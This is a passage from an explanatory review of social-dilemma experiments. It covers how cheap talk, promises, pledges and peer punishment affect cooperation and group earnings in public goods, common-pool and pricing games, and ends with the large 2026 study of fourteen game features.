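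The gap comes from how the questions were worded. Wang and colleagues asked how much a player should give to maximise her own benefit if the others had given 30 units. The older question was whether the amount that earns a player most in a single round depends on what the others give. A player might answer the first correctly and still think, for instance, that her choice influences the others' choices in the same round. Strømland and colleagues also cite an experiment with 2,042 people in which about 40 percent wrongly answered a question much like Wang and colleagues', again after passing a quiz. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with fewer control questions, and so could not show that better instructions had removed the confusion.

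Asking people whether they understood does not settle the question either. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8 percent of participants reported not fully understanding the task, and excluding them did not change the results, but people who misread the incentives usually don't know that they have.

Two experiments provide the best evidence against the view that cooperation decays only because players learn that keeping their tokens pays. In 1988 the economist James Andreoni restarted a repeated game after contributions had fallen, and cooperation resumed, though players who had learned this lesson should have gone on keeping their tokens. Fischbacher and Gächter had participants in half of their sessions fill in the table after the ten rounds, when contributions had fallen, instead of before. In those sessions 18 people wrote only zeros,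 against 14 in the others, and the tables as a whole did not differ significantly. A defender of the confusion account could answer that ten rounds teach people to keep their tokens without teaching them why, so they make the old mistake again after a restart or when given an unfamiliar table.

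## How talk without enforcement changes behaviour

The Indiana groups earned far more when they could talk, even though in theory promises that nobody enforces should change nothing. Psychologists and economists have tried to find out how general this result is and which part of a conversation produces it.

### The size of the effect

In 1995 David Sally reviewed experiments from 1958 to 1992. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) summarises his review and a later one by Daniel Balliet as showing that cooperation rises by an average of 40 percentage points when people can meet and talk before they choose.

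*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates of the effect of communication on cooperation. The average effect was a Cohen's d of 1.01, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation among individuals. This means that the average person who has talked cooperates more than about 84 in 100 people who have not. The effect was larger for face-to-face discussion (d = 1.21) than for written messages (d = 0.46), and it was larger in bigger groups.

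*Institutions and cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024) drew on many more experiments and still ranked talk among the strongest aids to cooperation, along with rewards and punishments. But the average effect was much smaller, with a d of 0.46 from 191 comparisons in 76 studies, according to the paper's supplement. A shift from meetings to computer messages in later experiments might explain part of the drop, though the supplement does not break the figure down by channel.

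The effect also varies a great deal between settings, so it matters what people can say to each other and to whom. Jin and colleagues' prediction interval, the range expected to contain 95 percent of new effects, runs from −0.69 to 1.62. If the effects follow a bell curve, talk would reduce cooperation in about one new setting in five.

### Understanding the game, or feeling like a group

Talk can raise cooperation even when the game is easy to understand. In the common-pool resource game, talk might help because a group can work out the best total faster together. Simin He and colleagues used a two-player game that leaves almost nothing to work out. Two cooperators earn 8 each and two defectors earn 4 each. If only one defects, she earns 12 and the other player gets nothing. Cooperation rose from 21 to 77 percent when players could talk freely.

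Another explanation is that conversation makes strangers care about one another. If talk works by teaching or bonding, its benefits should last after the talking stops. Janssen, Tyson and Lee (2014) tested this with a harvesting game in *The effect of constrained communication and limited information*. Five students moved figures around a shared screen for four minutes, collecting tokens worth 2 cents each. New tokens grew only next to existing ones, so a group that held back at first had more to collect later. The best possible harvest was about 665 tokens.

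Groups that could chat by text for three periods harvested significantly less in the next three, when they could not chat. In the version where players could chat only while harvesting, ten groups averaged 409 tokens with chat and 367 after it ended, and nine of the ten did worse without it. Groups that had not yet talked collected about 340, so some of the benefit may have lasted. Players knew which period was the last, which could also have lowered the later harvests, and an earlier experiment by Janssen and others found that cooperation held up after talk ended. The result therefore suggests that teaching and bonding don't fully explain why talk helps, though they may be part of the explanation.

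The best-known evidence for group identity comes from John Orbell, Alphons van de Kragt and Robyn Dawes. In 1988 they divided people into two subgroups and let each person keep some money or give it away. Money given away grew. Discussion within a subgroup increased giving only when the money went to that subgroup. They concluded that talk had created loyalty to the people in the room. But players could also make promises to those people, which might explain the result. In a second experiment, promises were associated with more cooperation only when everyone in the group had made one.

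In 1994, Norbert Kerr and Cynthia Kaufman-Gilliland tested whether discussion increases cooperation through concern for the group or through promises. They varied how much a cooperative act helped the group. If concern for the group is the reason, discussion should have a larger effect when cooperating helps more. If people are keeping promises, the effect should be the same regardless. Among 441 female students, the effect of discussion did not depend on how much cooperating helped, as the promise explanation predicts.

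Talk about something other than the dilemma usually does little to increase cooperation. In a 1977 experiment by Dawes and colleagues, 35 percent of people cooperated after an irrelevant conversation and 27 percent after none. *Group Discussion and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* reports that giving group members a shared fate, by tying their outcomes together in a lottery, neither made them feel more like a group nor increased cooperation. *Encouraging cooperation* found only a weak effect of solidarity from sorting people into groups. Conversation about an unrelated task did increase cooperation when the task required people to coordinate and had real consequences for them. The researchers attribute this to cooperative norms that the task brought to mind.

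### Promises, and reading the other person

He and colleagues compared several explanations in one experiment. Strangers played a two-player game once, after different amounts of contact. All pairs met at some point, but in the baseline they met only after choosing, so everyone had the same reason to worry about facing the other player. In one treatment, pairs could talk for two minutes but could not say anything that their later choice might turn into a lie. This ruled out "I will cooperate" but allowed talk about fairness, their studies or the game.

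| Contact before choosing | Cooperated | Both players cooperated | Average forecast of partner's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 4% | 34% |
| Ten seconds in silence | 24% | 8% | 37% |
| Two minutes of talk, no promises | 43% | 22% | 55% |
| Two minutes of free talk | 77% | 68% | 70% |

Seeing the other person made no measurable difference to cooperation. Talking without making promises raised the cooperation rate by 19 percentage points, and being allowed to make promises raised it by another 34. The researchers excluded 58 of their 334 participants, mostly for breaking the rules by signalling or promising, but including them changes the cooperation rates only modestly.

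Of the 74 people who could talk freely, 61 promised to cooperate and 54 of those did so. Of the 13 who made no promise, only three cooperated. This doesn't show that promising changed anyone's behaviour, because people who already intend to cooperate may be the ones who promise. In a trust experiment that He and colleagues describe, Ismayilov and Potters did not deliver some of the promises people had written. The writers tended to keep them anyway, but people who had exchanged only irrelevant messages were about as trustworthy. Ismayilov and Potters concluded that promises go with trustworthiness because trustworthy people make them. He and colleagues reply that promises must have some effect, because banning them in their own experiment lowered cooperation.

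Talk may also help people judge whom to trust. Conditional cooperators are willing to cooperate with each other if they can recognise each other. Without talk, players' forecasts of cooperation were about the same for partners who went on to cooperate as for partners who defected. After talk without promises, forecasts were 16 points higher for the partners who cooperated, and after free talk they were 37 points higher. This ability to predict partners' choices may not carry over to other settings, because two studies of television game shows found no correlation between partners' choices even though the partners had talked freely.

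He and colleagues estimated that 62 percent of the free-talk players would have cooperated if they had held the same forecasts but made no commitment. They attribute the remaining 15 points, or 26 percent of the total 56-point effect, to reluctance to break a promise, and the other 74 percent to players recognising their partners' types. The 26 percent figure probably understates the role of promises. Players were more optimistic after free talk partly because their partners had promised to cooperate, and a promise is only reassuring if people dislike breaking promises. Banning promises removed 34 of the 56 points, or about 60 percent. Two minutes of friendly conversation may also have made players like each other, so some of the 19 points from talk without promises may not reflect good judgement of character.

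### Why people keep their word

People may keep promises because they dislike lying or because they dislike disappointing someone who relies on them. In He and colleagues' game, defecting always earns a player 4 more than cooperating. If breaking a promise to cooperate feels as bad to her as losing k, she keeps it whenever k is above 4, whatever her partner expects. Her partner's expectations do matter if her motive is to avoid disappointing him.

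Now suppose that she minds only about disappointing people. She thinks her partner will cooperate and believes the partner puts the chance that she will do the same at q. The partner then expects 8q on average and gets nothing if she defects. If each unit of disappointment costs her g, she cooperates when

g × 8q > 4, or gq > 1/2.

A promise matters to her only because it raises her partner's expectations. Somebody else's promise would matter just as much if it raised those expectations by the same amount.

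In 2006 Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg published evidence for this second motive, which economists call guilt aversion. In their game one player decided whether to rely on another, who could then take advantage of her. When the second player could send a free-form message first, the first player was more likely to rely on the second, and the second was less likely to take advantage. Second players who thought that more was expected of them also took advantage less often. But someone who plans to behave well may assume that others expect it, which would produce the same correlation.

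In 2008 Christoph Vanberg tested whether people keep promises because they have given their word or because they would feel guilty about disappointing a partner's expectations. He switched some of the partners after they had exchanged messages. The player who had to decide knew about the switch and could see what someone else had promised her new partner. The new partner did not know about the switch, so he still expected as much as before. If guilt were the motive, the switch should have made no difference. Instead, players honoured their own promises, and treated a partner who held someone else's promise little better than one who held none.

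This supports the explanation that people prefer to keep their word, but guilt probably also plays a part. Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer later varied what promisees could expect without changing the promises, and found that people kept their promises more often when they believed the other person was counting on them. The two results are consistent if the other person's expectations matter mainly to people who have made a promise themselves.

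The effect of reproach is harder to isolate. Only the Indiana groups that met repeatedly could scold cheats, and their better results suggest that reproach helps. But Balliet found no statistically significant difference between talk before a repeated game and talk during it. *Communication among selected members improves cooperation in a social dilemma* (2025) describes a Japanese experiment in which six-person groups talked only once, for five minutes, halfway through a 20-round public goods game. They gave 81 percent of their tokens over the next ten rounds, against 19 percent in groups that only had a break, and contributions did not fall significantly during those rounds. These groups sustained cooperation with no later chance to reproach anyone, though cheating may have been too rare to need it.

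### Face to face, by chat, or in numbers

In 2003 Jeannette Brosig, Joachim Weimann and Axel Ockenfels varied how players communicated in a four-player public goods game. Talk increased cooperation only when the players could see one another while talking. In 2006 Olivier Bochet, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman compared face-to-face talk with an anonymous chat room and with a system that let players send only numbers stating how much they might contribute. The chat room worked almost as well as meeting in person, and sending numbers did not help on average.

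These results conflict on whether players have to see each other. In Janssen and colleagues' game, five groups that could type to each other before harvesting increased their average harvest from 271 to 480 tokens, which supports the view that typed chat can be enough. The silent meetings in the experiment by He and colleagues also suggest that seeing each other has little effect unless players can communicate.

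Researchers agree more that people need to use their own words. He and colleagues cite an experiment in which two people had to resist an exploitative leader together. They managed it when they could write freely, but messages that only stated an intended choice helped much less. Free text lets people respond to doubts and explain why they will cooperate. They can't do either by sending only a number, and a liar loses nothing by sending a false one.

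Bochet and Putterman examined the numerical messages more closely in 2009 and found that their average effect was zero because two opposite effects cancelled out. Some groups used the numbers to agree on high contributions, but in others people announced high contributions to mislead the rest, and contributions then fell very low.

Talk can also take up time that people would rather spend earning money. When Janssen and colleagues let players chat only while they were harvesting, messages fell from around 50 per group per period to around 10. The 12 groups that started without chat still harvested more once they had it. Their average harvest rose from 340 to 414 tokens, or 22 percent, and all 12 improved. The group that improved most sent only 14 messages over three periods, including "if we wait we can all get more". Groups that did well tended to combine commitments with statements about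 what everyone should do, while groups that did badly often used their messages to explain the game.

### When only some people can talk

In another version of the harvesting game, players could see only the area around their own figure, and their messages reached only players within six squares. The five groups that started without chat raised their harvest by 17 percent once they could chat, compared with 25 percent for groups whose messages reached everyone. This difference was not statistically significant.

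The Japanese experiment tested exclusion more directly. In some groups, the experimenters chose three of the six members by lot to meet while the others stayed at their computers. These groups gave 54 percent of their tokens, compared with 19 percent in groups that did not talk and 81 percent in groups where everyone met. The members who had met gave 68 percent, and those left out gave 39 percent.

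The researchers also used a questionnaire to classify people by how they would divide money with a stranger. Among those who preferred equal or jointly beneficial divisions, members excluded from the talk gave 58 percent, against 27 percent from similar people in groups without talk. Among those who favoured themselves, the figures were 27 and 10 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference. Talk among some members can therefore raise expectations even among those who never hear it, but mainly among those already inclined to cooperate.

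Excluding people from the conversation can also do harm. Abbink, Dong and Huang studied a three-person game in which any two players could exploit the third. When two of them could talk privately, the one left out expected to be exploited and contributed less. In Schmitt and colleagues' common-pool game, outsiders took advantage of the talkers' restraint. Neither problem could arise in the Japanese game, because nobody could single out a victim and an outsider's best choice didn't depend on what the others gave.

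### A pledge among forest users

Dannenberg and Martinsson (2015), in *The Effect of Nonbinding Agreements on Cooperation among Forest User Groups*, studied villagers in Nepal and Ethiopia who manage forests together and so have more shared history than students who meet in a laboratory. They tested a pledge instead of conversation. In groups of three, 111 people in Nepal and 123 in Ethiopia played a one-shot public goods game with an MPCR of 0.5. They then played again in new groups, where they could agree to contribute everything. The agreement took effect only if all three accepted, and nobody enforced it. Villagers knew the 15 to 20 people in their session, but not which of them were in their group.

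The pledge had little effect. In Nepal people gave 61.7 percent of their money in the ordinary game and 61.1 percent when they could make the pledge. In Ethiopia giving rose from 43.6 to 49.9 percent. That increase was statistically significant, but everyone played the ordinary game first, so practice could account for some of it.

The agreement was accepted by 59 percent of people in Nepal and 84 percent in Ethiopia. But because a single refusal blocked it, only 19 percent of people in Nepal and 59 percent in Ethiopia ended up in a group with an agreement. In randomly formed groups of eight, these acceptance rates would produce unanimity in about one group in 70 in Nepal and one in four in Ethiopia.

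Members of groups that unanimously pledged to give everything gave only 67 percent in Nepal and 54 percent in Ethiopia. People who accepted the pledge but whose group failed to agree gave almost the same, 69 and 50 percent. Those who refused gave much less, but most of that gap already existed in the ordinary game. The pledge showed who was cooperative but did not make people much more cooperative. That information could be useful to groups that can choose their members, but these groups could not.

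The villagers already cooperated more than students usually do, which left less room for improvement. The study also did not test what would have happened if they had sat down and talked.

### Where talk falls short

In Jin and colleagues' data, talk increased cooperation more when individual and group interests conflicted more sharply, though people might expect talk to fail when cheating is very profitable. They measured the conflict by dividing the gain from everyone cooperating instead of nobody doing so by the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs a player can get. This index falls towards zero as the conflict gets worse. It is one-third both in He and colleagues' game and in the standard four-player public goods game.

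That fits the Indiana results. In Ostrom's 1999 averages, talk before every round raised earnings by roughly the same amount with 10 tokens as with 25, a little over 60 points. The 25-token groups finished lower because they started lower. Strong temptation leaves a group further from full cooperation, but talk still helps.

A shared future isn't strictly necessary either. Players in the experiment by He and colleagues met once, and the researchers excluded pairs who were already friends, yet most players kept their promises. But the players were students from one university who might have run into each other later, so the experiment doesn't show how complete strangers would behave.

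A lack of repetition matters more when promises are anonymous and formulaic, as they were in the villages. But repetition does not make such promises effective if people break them. In 2015 Dannenberg reported an experiment in which students could repeatedly form the same kind of agreement. Groups that formed one at the start gave more at first, but then some members broke their word, and both the agreements and the cooperation collapsed.

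### The same promises in a cartel

In all these games, the people who talked helped their own group without harming outsiders. In 2012 Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann studied a case in which cooperation harms outsiders. Their players acted as firms selling identical products to buyers who chose the lowest price. If four firms charge the same high price, each gets a quarter of the sales. A firm that charges slightly less gets all the sales and nearly quadruples its profit, so the firms face a social dilemma. Standard theory predicts that they will undercut each other until hardly any profit is left.

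Fonseca and Normann compared markets of different sizes with and without communication. Firms that could talk made higher profits in markets of every size, and those in medium-sized markets gained the most. A likely reason is that two firms can often keep prices high without talking, while many firms struggle to do so even when they can talk. The players used their messages to agree on prices and settle disputes, much as the Indiana players had done over their tokens. They kept colluding after the experimenters stopped them communicating, unlike Janssen and colleagues' harvesters, who lost part of their gains. Real price-fixing agreements are cheap talk in much the same sense, because no court will enforce them.

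## How peer punishment raises cooperation, and what it costs

Peer punishment lets players who feel cheated pay to reduce the cheat's earnings. In the Indiana common-pool resource game, these fines did groups little or no good when players could not talk. Fines worked much better in the public goods game. Most later experiments follow a design that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, economists in Zurich, developed for that game.

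### One round of the standard design

In the first stage of each round, four players with 20 tokens each decide how much to put in the fund, with an MPCR of 0.4. In the second, they see what each member gave and can buy deduction points against any of the others. In a common version, a point costs the buyer 1 token and takes 3 tokens from the target. Afterwards, players see their own earnings and how much they lost to other people's points, but not who assigned the points. The instructions avoid words such as "punish" and "fine".

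Suppose three players each give all 20 of their tokens and the fourth gives nothing. Before any punishment, she has 44 tokens and the others have 24 each. If each of the three buys two punishment points against her, she loses 18 tokens and ends with 26, which is 6 fewer than the 32 she would have earned by giving her 20.

A player gains 0.6 tokens for every token she keeps out of the fund, and each punishment point takes 3 tokens from her. Withholding all 20 tokens gains her 12, so four points cancel the gain and a fifth leaves her worse off. The fine has to be larger if she doubts that anyone will impose it. If she expects a fine only half the time, it must exceed 24 tokens, or eight points, to deter her.

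Punishing also costs the punishers tokens. In the example they end with 22 each, and the group earns 92 tokens instead of 116, a fall from 75 to 25 percent on the normalised scale. If the free rider then starts giving everything, the group earns 12 tokens more per round than the original 116 and makes up the loss in two rounds. It recovers sooner if the other three would otherwise have stopped giving.

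### What the first experiments found

In 1986 the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi published an early experiment of this kind, run in Japan. Players in groups of four could pay into a punishment fund instead of fining one another directly. The experimenter then took money from whoever had given least to the group, taking more when the fund was larger. Contributions to the group rose when the fines could be heavy, and the people who trusted others least paid the most into the fund. Yamagishi later replicated the main findings with 48 groups of four in North America. The Americans were more trusting than the Japanese and cooperated more when there was no fund, but the two nationalities did not differ as predicted in how much they paid for punishment.

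Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, let players punish individual group members. Of the 112 students they recruited in Zurich, 40 played as partners, in ten groups, and 72 as strangers. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and some played the punishment rounds first. To stop partners from building reputations, the computer shuffled the order in which it listed the other members' contributions.

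| Average contribution (of 20 tokens) | Strangers, no punishment | Strangers, punishment | Partners, no punishment | Partners, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Last round | 1.9 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5 percent of partners gave all 20 tokens, while 53 percent of the same people gave nothing in the last round without it. Contributions jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced punishment and dropped as soon as they removed it, so players expected fines before receiving any. Receiving a fine also had an effect. Partners who lost points after giving less than 20 tokens gave more in the next round in 89 percent of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average. Among strangers the figures were 78 percent and 3.8 tokens.

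In this experiment, unlike the example above, each point took 10 percent of the target's first-stage earnings. Points got more expensive as a player assigned more of them to the same person, with one point costing 1 token and ten costing 30 in total. Partners who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points on average, enough to take about two-thirds of their earnings.

By a rough calculation from Fehr and Gächter's estimates, free riding under punishment clearly lost money among partners but only just did so among strangers. Each token by which a player fell short of the others' average brought her 0.42 more punishment points among partners and 0.24 more among strangers. At average contributions, each point cost her about 3 tokens among partners and 2.7 among strangers. Withholding one more token therefore cost a partner about 1.3 tokens in fines and a stranger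 about 0.65, while either gained 0.6 by keeping it.

This may help to explain why partners moved towards full contribution and strangers stayed near 12 tokens. Fehr and Gächter emphasise another reason, that partners share a history and can settle on a common standard. Strangers never settled on one, and in the last round only 14 percent of them chose the most common contribution, 15 tokens.

Later experiments confirmed that punishment raises contributions. In 2011, Daniel Balliet, Laetitia Mulder and Paul Van Lange combined 187 estimates of how rewards and punishments affect cooperation. Punishment had an average effect of d = 0.70, which means that the average person facing punishment cooperated more than about 76 in 100 people who did not face it. Rewards had an average effect of 0.51, which was not significantly different. These figures measure cooperation, not what people earn after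 the cost of punishment is subtracted.

### Punishing people one will never meet again

A partner who fines a free rider may be investing in her own future earnings, since she shares in whatever the free rider gives later. In the Zurich experiment, a stranger had almost no such reason, because the chance of meeting the same three people in the next round was below 0.05 percent. Fehr and Gächter (1999), the longer working paper of the same title, adds two sessions of 24 people in which nobody met anyone twice. Neither contributions nor punishment differed much from those of the ordinary strangers.

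In 2002 Fehr and Gächter published a larger experiment with 240 students, who again never met the same person twice. According to Kosfeld and Riedl's *Order without Law*, each punishment point now cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the person punished, and the effect on behaviour was about as large as before. More than four in five participants punished somebody at least once.

Fehr and Gächter called this altruistic punishment, because the punisher pays and, if the free rider reforms, the people the free rider meets next benefit. The term describes who gains and does not require a kind motive. Weber, Weisel and Gächter later sorted people by their contribution tables, then had them play a single round with punishment. The free riders punished practically as much as the conditional cooperators did. If punishment came from the same generosity that leads people to contribute, free riders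 should have punished less.

### Second-order free riding

Price et al. (2002) point out that second-order free riding is a problem for evolutionary as well as economic explanations. People who contribute but never punish avoid the fee for punishing and should do better than punishers, so a readiness to punish should die out unless something offsets this disadvantage.

In 2003 Robert Boyd and colleagues offered an answer, which the example illustrates. A contributor earns 20 tokens less than a free rider in the same group, however rare free riders are in the population. A contributor who punishes earns only 2 tokens less than one who does not, and loses nothing in groups without free riders. Once punishers are common, free riders are rare, so punishing costs very little and even a weak advantage for groups that contain punishers can keep punishment going. The argument explains how punishment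 can persist better than how it could have started, when free riders were common and punishers had to pay often.

People will also pay for punishment in advance if the cost is low enough. In *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good*, Kamei, Putterman and Tyran let players pay to build a scheme that imposes penalties. Players kept contributing to the scheme at high levels when its costs were low relative to the benefits of the public good. A modest willingness to cooperate was enough, because a small contribution to the scheme secured much larger contributions to the fund.

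### Why people pay to punish

Fehr and Gächter favoured anger as the explanation for punishment. They asked 33 people who had not taken part in the experiment to imagine giving 16 francs to a project while two others gave 14 and 18 and a fourth gave 2. On a scale from 1 to 7, these people rated their anger towards the fourth person at 5.7 on average. When the first three had given only 3, 5 and 7 francs, the average rating for the same gift of 2 francs was 3.8. People who imagined being the free rider expected even more anger, 6.3 in the first case and 4.2 in the second. This fits the idea that free riders give more because they expect an angry response, but the situations were imagined and nobody had to pay to act on their anger.

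Some people may punish because they dislike earning less than a free rider. In a model that Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, a person's satisfaction in a group of four is

own earnings − (α/3) × the total by which others are ahead of her − (β/3) × the total by which she is ahead of others,

where α and β measure how much she minds being behind and being ahead. Suppose one contributor buys a single point against the free rider and the other two contributors buy none. She pays 1 token and narrows the gap to the free rider by 2, but she falls 1 token behind each of the other two contributors. The changes in inequality cancel, and she has simply lost a token.

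If the other two each buy a point, her position changes. By not joining them she saves a token, but the free rider stays 2 tokens further ahead of her and she moves 1 token ahead of each fellow contributor. She prefers to pay if

(2α + 2β)/3 > 1, or α + β > 1.5.

At these prices, dislike of inequality therefore leads people to punish only if they expect others to punish too. In 2005, Armin Falk, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher set the price so that each token spent on punishment took just one token from the target, which left the gap between the two unchanged. A substantial share of cooperators still punished, so dislike of inequality can't be the only motive.

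A third motive is to enforce a norm. In Fehr and Gächter's partner groups, the punishment points a player received depended on how far her contribution fell below the others' average, and the level of that average made no significant difference. Players thus enforced the level of giving their group had already reached. People also enforce norms when they have lost nothing themselves. In 2004 Fehr and Fischbacher had observers watch one player divide money with another, and more than half paid to punish a divider who kept too much.

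### What the group pays

In the first round, Fehr and Gächter's groups earned roughly 40 percent less with punishment than without it. Partners earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, but strangers did so only in the last two rounds. By the final round, punishment had raised earnings by about 20 percent among partners and 10 percent among strangers.

Even these gains were much smaller than one would expect from the rise in contributions. If nobody had bought punishment points in the final round, partners would have earned about 41 percent more than they did without punishment, and strangers about 30 percent more. Fees and fines therefore took about half of the possible gain among partners and two-thirds among strangers. Punishment did worse in other settings. Across the first 320 conditions that Alsobay and colleagues tested, it raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent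 but lowered normalised efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63. In their 40 follow-up conditions, contributions rose by about as much, and efficiency fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68.

Much of the cost of punishment comes in the early rounds, so its net benefit depends on how long the game lasts. In 2008 Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds in groups of three that stayed together. In the short games, the gains from punishment did not cover its cost. In the long ones, groups with punishment earned clearly more than groups without it, because contributions stayed high and players rarely needed to fine anyone. Once people believe the threat of punishment, it sustains restraint with few fines, but the group first has to get through the costly early rounds.

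Rockenbach and Wolff (2009), in *Institution design in social dilemmas*, had 24 economics students in Erfurt write rules for the standard game in teams of four. Other participants played under the rules, and part of each team's course mark depended on how much those players earned. The teams could revise their rules after each of the first three tournaments. They used punishment and redistribution heavily at first and less later on. Rules with these components brought higher contributions but lower overall earnings. The result is suggestive at best, because there were only 22 usable sets of rules and the experimenters had to estimate the costs.

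### When the punished can hit back

The standard design hides who assigned the points, which protects punishers from revenge. In 2008 Nikos Nikiforakis added a third stage, in which players saw who had punished them and could pay to punish that person back. Players retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, contributions collapsed, and groups earned less than groups that had no punishment. Nikiforakis attributes the retaliation partly to a wish to get even and partly to strategy, since a player who retaliates may avoid being punished later.

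This result matters wherever people know one another, because a free rider usually finds out who acted against her. His players could retaliate only once per round, whereas feuds outside the laboratory can last much longer. But his players also could not explain their fines or agree on them beforehand, and the Indiana groups that had talked first wasted less money on punishment.

People who punish also tend to earn less than those who don't. Anna Dreber, David Rand, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak (2008) had 104 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In each round, a player could pay to benefit the other, gain at the other's expense, or pay 1 unit to make the other lose 4. The option to punish increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the players who earned most used it least. Successful players usually responded to defection by withholding cooperation, which also lowers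 the other player's earnings but avoids the fee for punishing.

The correlation between punishing and low earnings need not mean that punishing lowers earnings, since a player who keeps meeting defectors earns little and has more occasions to punish. Moreover, withholding cooperation in a pair hurts only the person who cheated, but in a public goods game it also hurts the members who contributed, and a fine is the only way to single out the free rider.

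### Does this happen outside the laboratory?

The philosopher of economics Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that we can learn less about real cooperation from the experiments than many readers assume. He accepted that laboratory players spend their own money to punish others and that this reveals something about their motives, but he doubted that such punishment sustains cooperation in real communities. He reviewed anthropological and historical accounts of small societies and found little evidence of individuals who make serious sacrifices to punish free riders on their own initiative. People in these accounts gossip about, ridicule and avoid offenders, which requires little sacrifice. When they use harsher penalties, they usually act together or through someone with recognised authority, so that no one person bears the burden or the risk of revenge.

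Fehr and Gächter's working paper gives everyday examples of both individual and collective punishment. In the fuel queues of 1979 in the United States, drivers fought people who pushed in, and one driver shot a man dead. This was individual, costly punishment of strangers, but a poor way to keep a queue in order. During the strike of 1984, British mining communities excluded strike-breakers from football teams, bands and choirs. This example fits Guala's account better, because whole communities took part and exclusion cost each member little.

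In a reply printed with Guala's article, Herbert Gintis and Fehr argued that organised punishment still needs people who are willing to take part in it, and that the same motives drive them. They added that people rarely punish at a loss to themselves because the threat works. This is plausible, and it happened in the 50-round laboratory games. But punishment would also be rare if few people were willing to punish, so we can't decide between the two views from rarity alone.

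There is field evidence on both sides. In 2011 Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd reported that Turkana herders in Kenya beat or fine men who desert or show cowardice in cattle raids. The penalties are severe, but the men's age-mates decide on them together, as Guala would expect. Chaudhuri's (2010) survey, *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments*, reports that expressing disapproval, giving advice and sorting people into like-minded groups also sustain cooperation, so groups have cheaper alternatives to fines.

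Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012) came closest to a direct test. They had actors break everyday norms, such as the rule against littering, in the main underground station in Athens, where nobody could expect to meet the offender again. A minority of passengers confronted the actors. In follow-up surveys, people said they held back because they feared the offender's reaction.

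## What decides whether punishment leaves a group better off

In the experiments described so far, punishment nearly always made people give more, but it left some groups richer and others poorer. Researchers have suggested many reasons, including the number of rounds, the price of a fine, and whether players can talk or retaliate. Most studies vary one or two of these and keep the rest fixed at values that differ between laboratories, so their results are hard to combine. Alsobay and colleagues instead varied 14 features in a single online experiment with 7,100 people, who made 147,618 decisions.

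### Fourteen features at once

Alsobay and colleagues treated each public goods game as a combination of settings. Five described the basic game: the number of players, the number of rounds (1 to 30), the MPCR, whether players could give part of their money or had to give all or nothing, and whether each round's 20 coins started in the player's own account or in the fund. Four concerned information: whether players could chat, see what others earned, see who had punished or rewarded whom, and know which round was the last. The other five covered punishment and rewards: whether each was available, what they cost, and how many coins they took or gave. Each game came in two versions that differed only in whether players could punish.

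The researchers first tested 320 conditions, chosen to spread evenly over the possible combinations of features, mostly with one group of players each. A single group is weak evidence about its own condition, but many varied conditions together show which features go with good or bad results. In a second wave, they drew 20 new games at random, registered them publicly in advance, and ran each with and without punishment, for 40 conditions of 8 to 12 groups each. They built their statistical models on the first wave and tested them on the second.

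| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 320 | 40 |
| Groups analysed | 335 | 417 |
| Share of money given, without and with punishment | 73% and 80% | 74% and 82% |
| Normalised efficiency, without and with punishment | 0.71 and 0.63 | 0.72 and 0.68 |
| Largest gain in efficiency | 0.56 to 0.80 (+43%) | 0.63 to 0.81 (+29%) |
| Largest loss in efficiency | 0.78 to 0.44 (−44%) | 0.72 to 0.40 (−44%) |

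The average loss of efficiency was statistically significant in the first wave (p = 0.005) but narrowly missed significance at the 5% level in the second (p = 0.056).

We can estimate the cost of punishment from the same figures. If players neither punish nor reward, normalised efficiency equals the share of money they give. First-wave groups that could punish gave 80 percent, so without fees and fines they would have reached about 0.80, but they reached 0.63. Punishment therefore raised efficiency by about 0.07 through extra giving and lowered it by about 0.17 through fees and fines. In the second wave, the gain was 0.08 and the loss was 0.14. These estimates are approximate because some games also allowed rewards.

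Contributions also had less room to rise with punishment than in most earlier experiments. Without punishment, Alsobay's players gave almost three-quarters of their money, compared with 38 percent for Fehr and Gächter's partners and 19 percent for their strangers. One reason Alsobay's players gave more is that about half of their online games had a chat window.

### How wide the range really is

The range from +43 to −44 percent is the experiment's best-known result, but these first-wave extremes are uncertain. Because most conditions had only one group, the researchers sorted similar games into 20 clusters and averaged within each. The best and worst of 20 noisy averages usually overstate the true effects. The effect of punishment was more than two standard errors from zero in only two clusters, one with a gain and one with a loss, and the cluster with the 44 percent loss was not among them.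 The second wave is better evidence because it had more groups per game. Its largest loss was the same, but its largest gain was only 29 percent.

The researchers estimate that real differences between games explain about a third of the variation in the measured effects, and that chance explains the rest. A standard calculation from the 20 published cluster estimates gives a standard deviation of about 0.07 for the true effects, so the true effect in most clusters would be within 0.14 of the average. Individual games must vary more than that, because each cluster mixes several games. Punishment clearly helps in some settings and harms in others, but its effect in a typical setting is probably much smaller than the headline range suggests.

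*Science* published the study in April 2026 as *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2026). The abstract gives the same range of effects, numbers of conditions and participants, and ranking of the leading features as the 2025 version. It does not include the average contributions and efficiencies, so the averages above are from the 2025 version.

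### Talk first, the price of a fine last

To rank the features, the researchers used their best model to predict how efficient a group would be with punishment, given the game's settings and how efficient groups were without punishment. They then shuffled one feature at a time among the second-wave games. If the predictions depend on whether a game had chat, for example, they should get worse when the chat labels are shuffled.

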